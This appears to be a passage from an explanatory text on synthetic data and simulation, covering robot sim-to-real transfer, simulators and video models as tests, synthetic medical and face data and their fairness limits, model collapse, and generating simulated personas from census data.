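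Choosing the ranges by hand took months, and changes to the machine could make them useless. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the old controller on OpenAI's modified hand, and the median fell from 13 block rotations to 2. They turned to automatic domain randomisation, which starts with one simulator and widens the ranges as the controller masters them. The best controller trained this way reached a median of 42 rotations.

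The same method let the hand manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. In ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, the hand completed a sequence of 15 face turns six times and a full scramble of 26 turns twice. With cameras alone, it completed the shorter sequence twice and never completed the full one.

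A good score in simulation can be misleading. When this project's vision network was trained without randomisation, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

### When randomisation leaves only a small gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which training a controller for average performance across simulators is good enough. In their setup, the developer has N simulators, one of which matches reality, but does not know which one. They define the gap as the reward the best possible controller would collect in the real world minus the reward the controller trained across the simulators collects there.

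Suppose some controller falls short of the best possible reward by at most C in each of the N simulators. Its average shortfall is then at most C. The randomised controller has the highest average reward of any controller, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its total shortfall is at most N × C. Because no shortfall can be negative, the shortfall in any one simulator cannot exceed that total. In the worst case, the entire total falls in the one simulator that matches reality, and the gap is N × C.

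The rest of the proof shows that C can be small. Chen and colleagues construct a controller with a memory, which tries out its surroundings, works out which simulators fit what it observes, and acts accordingly. If every two simulators differ clearly somewhere, the gap over a task of H steps grows only with a power of log H. If some are nearly alike, the gap is at most of the order of

D × √(N³ × H × log(NH)),

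where D is the number of steps it takes, on average, to get from any situation to the hardest one to reach from there. This grows only slightly faster than the square root of H, so on long tasks the loss per step becomes small. They also prove that no controller can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(DNH).

The result requires that one of the simulators matches reality, that the controller has a memory, and that the robot can recover from any mistake. If the robot can get into a situation it can't leave, such as a car crash, D is infinite and the controller may lose nearly everything.

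When settings vary continuously, the share of sampled simulators that are close to reality replaces 1/N in the bound. Suppose a developer varies seven settings, and a fifth of each range is close to the true value. Only about one simulator in 78,000 is then close on all seven, which makes the bound enormous. OpenAI's hand worked far better than this worst-case calculation suggests, probably because one way of gripping a block suits many levels of friction. The formula is still a reason not to widen the ranges without limit. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a compromise in which developers use recordings from the real machine to concentrate the distribution on plausible settings while keeping some spread.

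### Adapting on the real machine

A controller with a memory can adapt while it works, without further training. OpenAI's hand managed a median of 13 rotations with a memory and 3.5 without one. After the hand had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. It became about 1.6 seconds faster per flip over the trial, and slowed down again when they erased its memory. When they disabled a joint partway through, it failed more often at first and then partly recovered. Adapting takes time, and the controllers seemed most likely to drop the cube in the first moments, before they had learned how it behaved.

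Developers can also continue training with real data. Tobin and colleagues describe an object detector trained on realistic rendered images and then on about 500 real ones that needed no hand labelling. Other methods they discuss need labelled real data or a way to score success on the real machine, and both can be hard to get. Hwangbo and colleagues note that learning a complex skill entirely on a robot typically takes weeks or months, and that a half-trained controller may make the robot move suddenly and chaotically. Real data also correct a controller only for conditions in which the machine has already worked.

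### Simulators as tests

When developers use a simulator to choose between controllers, its scores must rank the controllers correctly, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. Akkaya and colleagues compared a controller trained with hand-picked randomization ranges, which averaged 42.5 block rotations in simulation, with one trained with automatic ranges, which averaged 40.5. On the real hand the order reversed, with averages of 2.7 and 13.3.

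Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured this kind of agreement for robots that navigate a room. They scanned a laboratory with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, built a virtual copy, and ran nine controllers over the same routes in both, for a total of 810 runs. If sᵢ is controller i's score in simulation, rᵢ its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, then their sim-to-real correlation coefficient is

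Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

The coefficient equals 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when simulated scores don't help predict real ones. The coefficient for success rates was 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 public competition. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

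Much of the difference came from a flaw in the simulator. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, as video game characters do. The controllers had learned to take shortcuts by steering into obstacles, but the real robot stopped on contact. This is simulator overfitting, in which a trained system learns behavior that works only because of the simulator's mistakes.

The team tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the coefficient to 0.844. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the coefficient rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of controller pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings and calculated the new coefficients on the same nine controllers, so the figures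 are probably somewhat too high for new ones. But the main change has a clear physical reason, which makes it more credible than a setting that merely happened to fit.

Adding random error to the simulator made it a worse test, although the controller that did best in reality had trained with the most random error. Unrealistic variation can help in training, but variation in a test has to resemble what the real robot experiences.

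A simulated test also has to resemble the particular task the robot will do. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared vision systems for robots on real tasks and on CortexBench, a general set of simulated tasks. The correlation between real and simulated performance was −0.475, so systems that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse in reality. When the simulations were built to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

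Li, Hsu and colleagues built such matched tests, called SIMPLER, for robot arms. They fitted the simulated arms to recordings, as described above, and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, whose textures also came from photographs. They then tested controllers trained on real data. Across about 1,500 trials, simulated and real success rates correlated strongly.

They proposed a second measure because a correlation can drop when controllers are about equally good and chance decides their order. For each controller, the mean maximum rank violation finds the others that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. These differences are then averaged over all controllers. Suppose three controllers succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of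 simulated ones. The last two are in the wrong order, but they differ by only 5 points in reality, so the result is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 3 points. The measure does not reflect that all the simulated scores are at least 20 points too low, which is acceptable for choosing a controller but not for estimating how often the robot will fail.

*AutoEval* (2025) describes a system in which real robots run tests without human supervision. Its results agreed with those of human-run tests more closely than SIMPLER's did. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a collection of simulated tasks, reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results and 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

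### Testing inside learned video models

Building a simulated kitchen with every object in it takes a lot of work, so since 2025 several groups have instead used video world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. The controller receives a generated image and outputs a movement, and the world model generates the next image. A person or another AI model then judges from the finished video whether the robot succeeded. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that this method preserved the ranking of controllers. Their model reproduced the arm's movements well but was less accurate in predicting what happened to the objects the arm touched.

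In the largest check of this kind, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested eight controllers for a two-armed robot, both in more than 1,600 real trials and in a video model adapted from Google's Veo. On familiar tasks, the simulated results ranked the controllers accurately, though the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up, and rebuilt the same scenes on real tables. For the best controller, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least and the new object the most. Its predicted success rates across the four changes correlated with the real ones at 0.86. The controllers had not been trained on these conditions, but they were still tabletop scenes close to those the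 video model had learned from. All the controllers handled new objects so poorly that the comparison could hardly separate them.

Other groups report similar agreement. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, but also that video models sometimes show a robot succeeding where it would fail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six controllers, with 90 matched sessions each. Its model received each controller's actions in advance, so the controllers did not have to react to the model's mistakes.

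The success rates themselves are less reliable, and no fixed correction would repair them, because Google's model made the tasks too hard while both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them too easy. Rankings can also be wrong. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the order of two controllers when run at a faster, rougher setting that generated each image in only two steps. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model that ranks familiar controllers correctly may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the video. Kadian and colleagues' wall-sliding robots exploited an error of this kind in an ordinary simulator.

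### Simulated road users

A car's own movements are easier to simulate than the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it. The simplest way to simulate them is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers do not react to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the vehicle behind it may drive straight through it. Simulated drivers that follow rules, such as keeping a set distance, do react, but more uniformly than people.

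Developers can also train a model on recordings of real traffic. The model uses the map and everyone's recent movements to predict a range of possible next movements for each road user, picks one at random, and repeats this a fraction of a second later. Small errors accumulate over these steps, as in the simulation lemma, so a simulated cyclist who drifts a few centimetres too far each time eventually rides along the pavement.

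To score realism, researchers can hide the end of a recording, let the model continue the scene many times, and check whether the real speeds, distances and turns fall where the simulated ones are common. If the real driver slowed to 20 kilometres per hour at a crossing and almost none of the simulated drivers did, the model scores badly. A single continuation could differ from the recording and still be realistic, because a driver who turned left might as easily have gone straight on. Researchers can also count how often simulated cars collide or leave the road.

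A score of this kind mostly reflects ordinary traffic, because that is what recordings contain. It can therefore be good despite a coverage error in the rare events that matter most for safety, such as a child running out between parked cars. There may also be response error, because the recorded people were mainly reacting to human drivers, and pedestrians may step out more boldly in front of a car they expect to stop. Checking this requires recordings of people around driverless cars.

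Video world models also simulate driving, but a realistic picture of a street does not ensure that the people in it behave realistically. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* mentions GAIA-3, a driving model whose developers list testing controllers among its uses. It also describes OmniDreams, which generates only what the car's sensors would pick up, while a separate simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics.

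Li, Hsu and colleagues note that companies commonly test self-driving software in simulation before using it on the road. Linking simulated safety to real safety is much harder than comparing success rates for robot arms, because serious crashes are rare. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than that, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A study like Kadian and colleagues', with nine controllers, would need billions of miles. Researchers can compare more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses, but they must then assume that these events rise and fall with crashes. The correlations reported for robot arms give little support for that assumption, since they concern tasks at which the robots often fail.

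### Why transfer often works for machines

Developers already know the laws of mechanics and only have to find the right numbers for them. They can weigh a leg and measure a joint, and under four minutes of recordings were enough to model the part of the ANYmal robot that they couldn't describe in equations. When they couldn't measure a value, they could often give a range that was sure to contain it, which is the main condition in Chen and colleagues' theory.

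Testing on a real robot also exposes simulator errors quickly. A bad motor model made ANYmal fall at its first step, and OpenAI's hand dropped the block within seconds. In both cases the team could change the simulator and try again. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours of robot time to find that their simulator was a poor test. Scoring the controllers again under new settings took less than a minute of computing.

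These advantages weaken when the simulation includes people. A car company can measure its own brakes, but it has no comparable way to measure how a driver in the next lane will respond when the car brakes, and an error in simulating that driver may go unnoticed for millions of miles.

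## Synthetic patient records and face images for under-represented groups

Developers cannot use the laws of mechanics to calculate how a skin cancer looks on every skin colour, or how heart disease progresses in every group of patients. When they have little data on some groups, they can instead fit a generator to the cases they have. A generator is a model that learns the patterns in a set of records or images and produces new ones with similar patterns. The developers use it to produce extra cases for those groups, then train a diagnostic program or a face recognition system on them, usually together with the real cases.

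### What a generator can draw on

Many recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Developers also supply labels during training, such as the diagnosis and the patient's sex, so that they can later request, for example, an X-ray of a woman with fluid in her lungs.

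Suppose a clinic has 10,000 skin images, of which 100 show dark skin and only two of those show melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A generator trained on these images can combine what it learned from the many melanomas on light skin with what it learned from the 98 other images of dark skin. The synthetic images are useful if melanoma looks much the same on dark skin apart from the surrounding colour. If it tends to have a different shape or appear on a different part of the body, the generator can learn little about those differences from two examples. If the clinic had no images of dark skin, it would have a coverage error that it could not fix with its own data.

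More information can come from unlabelled images of the group, a generator trained on a wider collection, or medical knowledge. The data-processing inequality still applies, so the synthetic images cannot contain more information about the group than these sources do, but they can help a classifier use that information better. If nearly all the images of a cancer come from men, a classifier may learn to treat signs of male sex as signs of cancer. Adding synthetic images of women with the cancer makes this shortcut less useful.

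### Generated medical images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested the method on skin photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. They trained a diffusion model on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones. They then generated images with every group equally represented, keeping each disease as common as before, and trained a classifier on the real and synthetic images together. They tested the classifier on new images from the original source and from other sources.

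The largest gains came with skin photographs. The labelled training images came from patients in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions. In one experiment, the team limited the training set to 100 images of the less common sex. Adding synthetic images improved the classifier's sensitivity by 27.3% on new images from the original source and by 63.5% on 6,639 images from Australia. Sensitivity here is the share of cases of three high-risk cancers that the classifier recognised. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images shrank by a factor of 7.5. But the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia, so the method had already used some data from the test population. The result fits Ben-David and Urner's proof that unlabelled cases from the target population help.

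The chest X-rays were a stricter test of a new population, because neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on any images from the test database. The team trained on 201,055 X-rays from one database and tested on 17,723 from another. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Synthetic images raised the average AUC for five conditions by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. Women already supplied about 40% of the training images, so they were not a missing group. The gap between racial groups shrank by 31.7% in the original database, but the second one has no race labels, so the team could not check whether this improvement carried over.

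On tissue slides, which differ between hospitals mainly in their staining, the best version was 48.5% more accurate at a new hospital than a classifier trained on unaltered real images. It was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with randomly changed colours, so a much simpler method would have provided most of the gain.

Ktena and colleagues recommend synthetic images as a complement to collecting more data, and warn that a generator may produce incorrect images or too narrow a range of them for some groups. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* presents HealthGen, a generator fitted to intensive-care records, and reports that its synthetic patients made later predictions fairer. Neither result guarantees fairness at other hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* studied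 other ways of reducing group differences and found that fairness achieved on the original data did not carry over to new populations.

### Simulated patients built from guidelines

Developers can also write a generator by hand, without using patient records. Synthea, an open-source program, creates artificial residents from census data and moves them through 38 modules, each a flow chart for a condition or circumstance such as asthma or homelessness. The program picks each step at random, according to set probabilities. For example, a child of a given age may develop an ear infection, see a doctor and receive an antibiotic or a painkiller. The steps and probabilities come from public statistics, clinical guidelines, medical literature and experts.

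Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, compared about 1.2 million of Synthea's artificial Massachusetts residents with published figures on real health care. The ages and sexes matched well. The quality of care did not:

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients up to date with bowel cancer screening | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of COPD, a chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% |
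| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% |

None of the 241,311 simulated patients with high blood pressure got it under control. The simulated surgery patients had no complications. There were only 207 operations, but at the real rate about six complications would be expected, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.2%. The figure for lung disease is less certain because it is based on 409 admissions and rose to 4.7% when Chen and colleagues counted more kinds of admission.

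The screening rate is close to the national figure of 69.8%, which suggests that Synthea can model whether patients receive a service. It was much worse at modelling what happens to them afterwards, which is response error in a population whose composition is nearly right. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the assumption that doctors follow guidelines, which they often don't. A program trained on these records would learn that treatment for high blood pressure never works.

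The study did not compare results by race. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that an earlier comparison did so for type 2 diabetes and found errors in age at diagnosis, survival, and how common the disease was in each racial group. Guidelines describe the care patients should receive, so they are a poor source of information about a group that doctors treat differently in practice.

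### Watson for Oncology

IBM engineers and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center made up the patient cases used to train IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes parts of two slide presentations from summer 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors supplied the treatment recommendations used in training.

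According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test with no real patient. The slides contained no mention of harm to patients.

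IBM told Fortune (2018) that the account was "not an accurate or timely representation", and said it had since updated the software many times. Memorial Sloan Kettering also defended the made-up cases. It said developers had first used historical records, but these did not always reflect the newest standards of care and covered only the treatments its own doctors had chosen. That is a reasonable argument for writing cases by hand, since old records cannot show how to use a new drug. But in February 2017, IBM's public product information still referred to "thousands of historical cases".

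The slides show that the program was trained on a small number of hypothetical cases and gave some dangerous advice, but not how much of the bad advice came from the cases being hypothetical. STAT describes no comparison with a version trained on real patients. Norden also criticised the small number of cases, which IBM had chosen without statistical advice, and the reliance on a few doctors whose preferences sometimes departed from national guidelines. The program would have learned the same preferences from real records labelled by those doctors.

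### Face recognition trained on synthetic faces

A face recognition system converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. Training it requires many pictures of each of several thousand people. To make a synthetic training set, developers typically invent embeddings for people who do not exist and generate a set of pictures from each embedding.

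Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, compared their synthetic sets with CASIA-WebFace, a widely used collection of about half a million photographs of real people. Averaged over five standard tests on real faces, a system trained on half a million synthetic images was right 93.89% of the time, compared with 94.79% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace. Accuracy was 94.93% with 12 million synthetic images and 97.23% with 4 million real photographs.

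The differences between groups were much larger with synthetic training data than with real data. On a test of eight groups defined by race and sex, the system trained on half a million synthetic images recognised between 82.2% (Asian women) and 94.9% (white women) of genuine matches. With CASIA-WebFace, a set of real images, the range was 98.8% to 99.8%. Scores that close to 100% leave little room for gaps, but on a harder test the gap was still 12.6 percentage points with the synthetic set and 5.1 with the real one. Racial balance does not explain the real set's advantage, since 84.5% of its faces are Caucasian, according to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025). *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review, found a similar pattern on another test, where most synthetic sets gave worse results than real data for every ethnic group and always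 favoured Caucasian faces.

Wu and colleagues also tested face recognition on pairs of identical twins, where guessing would be right half the time. The model trained on their best synthetic set scored 50.15%, while models trained on the two real sets scored 54.2% and 64.2%. Generators of this kind keep invented people's embeddings far apart so that each person is distinct. The synthetic population therefore contains no twins, and a model trained on it never learns to tell twins apart.

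The newest attempt to correct the racial gap is Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*. They trained a model on about 50,000 real embeddings labelled by race, age and gender, and then generated people evenly across the labels. To measure fairness, they set the recognition system to accept a fixed share of false matches and calculated, for each group,

share of the group's genuine matches missed / share of all genuine matches missed.

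A value of 1 means that the group fares no worse than the population as a whole. For the worst-off racial group, the ratio for SynthFaces averaged 1.10 over five tests, compared with 1.28 and 1.53 for two other synthetic sets. But its overall accuracy was lower than theirs, averaging 76.4%, and the ratio can improve simply because a system misses more matches in every group. If a system misses 2% of matches overall and 4% in one group, the ratio is 2. If it misses 60% overall and 66% in that group, the ratio is only 1.1, although the gap has grown from two percentage points to six. The disparity in accuracy between groups was also lowest for SynthFaces, at 0.043 against 0.068 and 0.087. The comparison did not include a system trained on real faces.

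Karpukhin and colleagues had to discard many of the synthetic people they generated for combinations of race and age that were rare in the training data, because they were too similar to one another. Asking a general image generator for a balanced mix of people worked worse. The labels were fairly balanced, but the faces were even more alike than when the request mentioned no groups.

Other results are mixed. *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition* (2026) reports higher accuracy and smaller differences between ethnic groups when rewards guide the generator. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) found that synthetic blurry images raised accuracy but did not consistently reduce these differences. In that study, false matches remained most common for African faces.

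Synthetic faces may already be good enough for comparing systems. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) tested 24 systems on 12 synthetic sets and seven real ones. Rankings from the two best synthetic sets matched those from the real sets about as well as the real sets' rankings matched one another. As with robot simulators, similar rankings do not show how often a system will fail or for whom.

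### How rare cases disappear

If developers fit a new generator to an old one's output, rare cases can vanish by chance. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease and a generator reproduces this rate perfectly. The probability that a sample of M records contains no case of a disease with rate q is

(1 − q)ᴹ,

which for 1,000 records is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A second generator fitted to such a sample would put the rate at zero, and no later generator trained only on its output could restore the disease. A lucky sample might contain two cases, which would double the rate and lower the risk in the next round. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that if the process continues indefinitely, all the records eventually become identical. The probability that the disease is lost is then 1 − q, or 99.9%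 here.

They call this model collapse, and also observed it in a series of language models, each trained on text generated by the one before. The output drifted towards text that the original model was most likely to produce, but also included errors that the original would never have made. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. In the disease example, 100 fresh real records per round would include a case about 10% of the time, so a disease that had disappeared from the data could return.

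Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add synthetic data to their old data instead of replacing it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of training rounds. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i², so the total stays bounded (the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64). In their experiments, language models trained on accumulating data did not get worse, but a face generator slowly did. Its images still varied by gender but lost glasses and accessories, so a limit on the average error does not protect every rare feature.

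Later work has found further limits to the remedy. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that fresh real data may be necessary in every round. Even that may not be enough, according to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026). In that study, Zhang, Du and Luhan trained image generators on pictures of clothing and bags for six rounds, mixing new real pictures with generated ones, some of which they had randomly distorted. More than a fifth of the final pictures still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, a loss that counting the members of a group would not have revealed.

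Filtering out poor synthetic cases can also do harm. A hospital that keeps only the cases resembling its own incomplete records will discard the kinds of patients it has rarely treated, and Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that such filtering speeds up model collapse. In language models, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that differences between demographic groups widened before the usual measures showed any decline.

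### Diversity without the people concerned

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that makes a dataset look diverse without representing the people it appears to include. One of them had used a commercial tool to create faces for testing recognition systems, and when asked to choose race at random, it returned mostly white people. They also discuss Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 artificial people built from scans of 511 real ones, only 30 of them Black men. Software varied the hair, clothing and expressions, but nobody knows how these features are distributed among real faces. The number of artificial Black men would suggest far more variety than 30 scans can provide, and a company could use it to answer critics without involving anyone from the group.

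The argument is strongest against using such counts as evidence of fairness. The overly similar invented people in SynthFaces are an example of the problem, although the team found the similarity by measuring variety within each group. Ktena and colleagues show that synthetic cases can still help real patients, but developers can establish this only by testing on real patients from the groups concerned.

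Whitney and Norman's other objection is about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data. If a company trains a generator on photographs collected this way and passes on only the generated faces, investigators will find it harder to trace the originals, and the people photographed will lose a means of objecting.

Privacy is also the main argument for synthetic data. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that many collections of real faces include people who never consented, some of them children, and that publishers have withdrawn several such collections. Synthetic records can give researchers a substitute for health data that hospitals are not allowed to share. Whitney and Norman accept synthetic data made from real data that people properly consented to provide.

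A generator can memorise and reproduce its training examples, so generated data are not automatically private. Ktena and colleagues list memorisation of rare conditions and attributes as an unsolved problem. Wu and colleagues discard any generated face that is too similar to a real one in the training set, and Karpukhin and colleagues check the distance to the nearest real face but do not claim a formal guarantee. When a group has only a few real members in the training data, a generator that stays close to those examples may expose them, while one that moves away has little data on what other members look like. Synthea avoids the privacy risk by using no individual records, but its treatment outcomes depend entirely on what its developers wrote into the modules.

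## How simulated people are generated

A simulated customer begins as a list of attributes, such as age, education and job. The developer chooses the attributes, estimates how common each combination is, and draws individuals at random. A language model often adds details such as hobbies and opinions before the persona goes into a prompt. These steps can introduce errors before the simulated person answers any questions.

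### Choosing the attributes

Developers usually start with demographic attributes because census offices publish figures on them, but these attributes explain little of how people answer many questions. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets in which people rated short texts for qualities such as politeness or toxicity and gave some details about themselves. They used regression to predict each rating from the rater's attributes. The attributes accounted for at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings (R²) in any dataset, and for less than 5% in seven of the ten.

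The attributes explained much more of the 2012 US presidential vote, about 72%, but they included political attitudes and behaviour. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, used ten mostly demographic attributes to predict how 2,882 Americans voted in 2024. A regression predicted 64.8% of the votes correctly, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 predicted 61.0% correctly. Guessing "Harris" every time would have been correct for 53.2%.

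Attributes help more when they are closely related to the question. Li and Yao also had GPT-4.1 predict 100 people's views on whether medical treatments are worth their cost, a question that divided the public almost evenly. Accuracy was 59% with 33 general facts about each person, and 75% with another 30 about their health habits and beliefs. For the shop, a customer's patience with machines may matter more than age, but no census measures it.

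A low R² means that people with the same attributes often answer differently. If the attributes explain 5% of the variance in real answers and a simulator gives everyone with the same attributes their group's average answer, the simulated answers have only 5% of the real variance and about 22% of the real standard deviation. This shortfall in variation is called under-dispersion.

On a range of survey questions, the best model Hu and Collier tested this way captured 81% of the variation that a regression could explain. When the attributes explained less than 10% of the variation, the models captured almost none of that share. The models date from 2023, but even a better one could not tell apart two people with identical descriptions.

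### From census totals to a joint distribution

The developer next needs the joint distribution, the share of people who have each combination of attributes. Iterative proportional fitting estimates it from census totals and a smaller sample that records the attributes together. Beckman, Baggerly and McKay used this method for their artificial households.

Suppose the shop wants 1,000 simulated adults from a town where 600 adults are under 50 and 400 are 50 or older, and where 300 have a degree and 700 do not. The shop also has a sample of 100 people from the wider region.

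| Step | Under 50, degree | Under 50, no degree | 50 or over, degree | 50 or over, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional sample | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Match the age totals | 240 | 360 | 80 | 320 |
| Match the education totals | 225 | 371 | 75 | 329 |
| Repeat until both match | 226 | 374 | 74 | 326 |

The sample has 50 people in each age group, so the program multiplies the younger group by 12 and the older group by 8. That gives 320 people with degrees, which is 20 too many. It then multiplies everyone with a degree by 300/320 and everyone without one by 700/680. This corrects the education totals but leaves 596 people under 50 instead of 600. After a few more rounds, both the age and education totals match their targets.

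Any number of younger graduates from 0 to 300 would fit the totals alone. The method gives 226 because it preserves the odds ratio in the sample, (20 × 40) / (30 × 10), or about 2.67. If age and education are related differently in the town than in the region, the table is wrong even though every total is right. A developer with no sample who assumed that age and education are unrelated would get 180. A sample with no older graduates would cause a coverage error, because zero multiplied by any number is zero and the table would contain no older graduates either.

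As attributes are added, the totals determine even less about how many people have each combination. Ten attributes with four categories each have about a million combinations, but their totals provide only 30 independent figures. The rest of the information has to come from a sample or an assumption.

### Right totals, wrong combinations

NVIDIA publishes sets of personas called Nemotron-Personas. By August 2026 it had published ten, covering regions with about 2.4 billion inhabitants, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). NVIDIA generates the demographic part of each persona with a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies which attributes depend on which others. To keep the model manageable, NVIDIA assumes that some attributes are unrelated. *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) explains that in the US set, for example, occupation does not depend on postcode once education, age and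 sex are known.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, checked the Korean set of one million records against official statistics. Age and sex matched closely, and the provinces' shares were off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. But NVIDIA had let sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation without interactions, and many combinations involving occupation were wrong. Women were 29% of machine operators in the set and 10% in the official figures. In the set, 40% of people with degrees in education had professional jobs, compared with 83% in a national survey of graduates. That survey dates from 2018 and covers a narrower group, but the gap was wider when Bae used only personas aged 23 to 26 with four-year degrees.

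The simulated population also had too few men in military service. About 1% of the simulated men aged 19 to 25 were on active duty. South Korea has conscription, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are serving at any time.

In the US set, about half the simulated construction labourers were women, compared with roughly 4% in census data, so a company surveying them about work boots would hear from about as many women as men. The problem was much smaller in some other countries. Bae checked six occupation groups each for France and Brazil against labour-force data. None of the French groups and only one of the Brazilian groups exceeded the threshold for a mismatch, although broader occupation groups can hide errors.

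### Adding detail and writing the prompt

A language model can expand a demographic record into a detailed description of a person. In NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, the process starts with five personality scores drawn from a bell curve. Each score becomes a short phrase about a trait, such as how organised the person is. The demographic record comes next, and a language model then writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. In a further request, a language model uses all this to write nine descriptions of the same person, for example as a worker, a patient and a traveller.

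Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested whether such additions make simulated opinions more accurate. They compared four levels of persona:

| Level | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Census attributes only | Age, sex, race, state | Drawn from census data on how these occur together |
| Added objective attributes | Also income, education, occupation and similar facts | A language model, choosing mostly from fixed categories |
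| Added subjective attributes | Also personality, politics, religion and habits | A language model, often in its own words |
| Free description | A prose portrait based on the census attributes | A language model, with few restrictions |

Li and colleagues gave the model a persona and a multiple-choice question, and told it to be faithful to the persona, always pick an answer and avoid "overly politically correct views". They tried several wordings intended to keep the model neutral, but the results did not differ substantially.

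### When a model writes more of the persona

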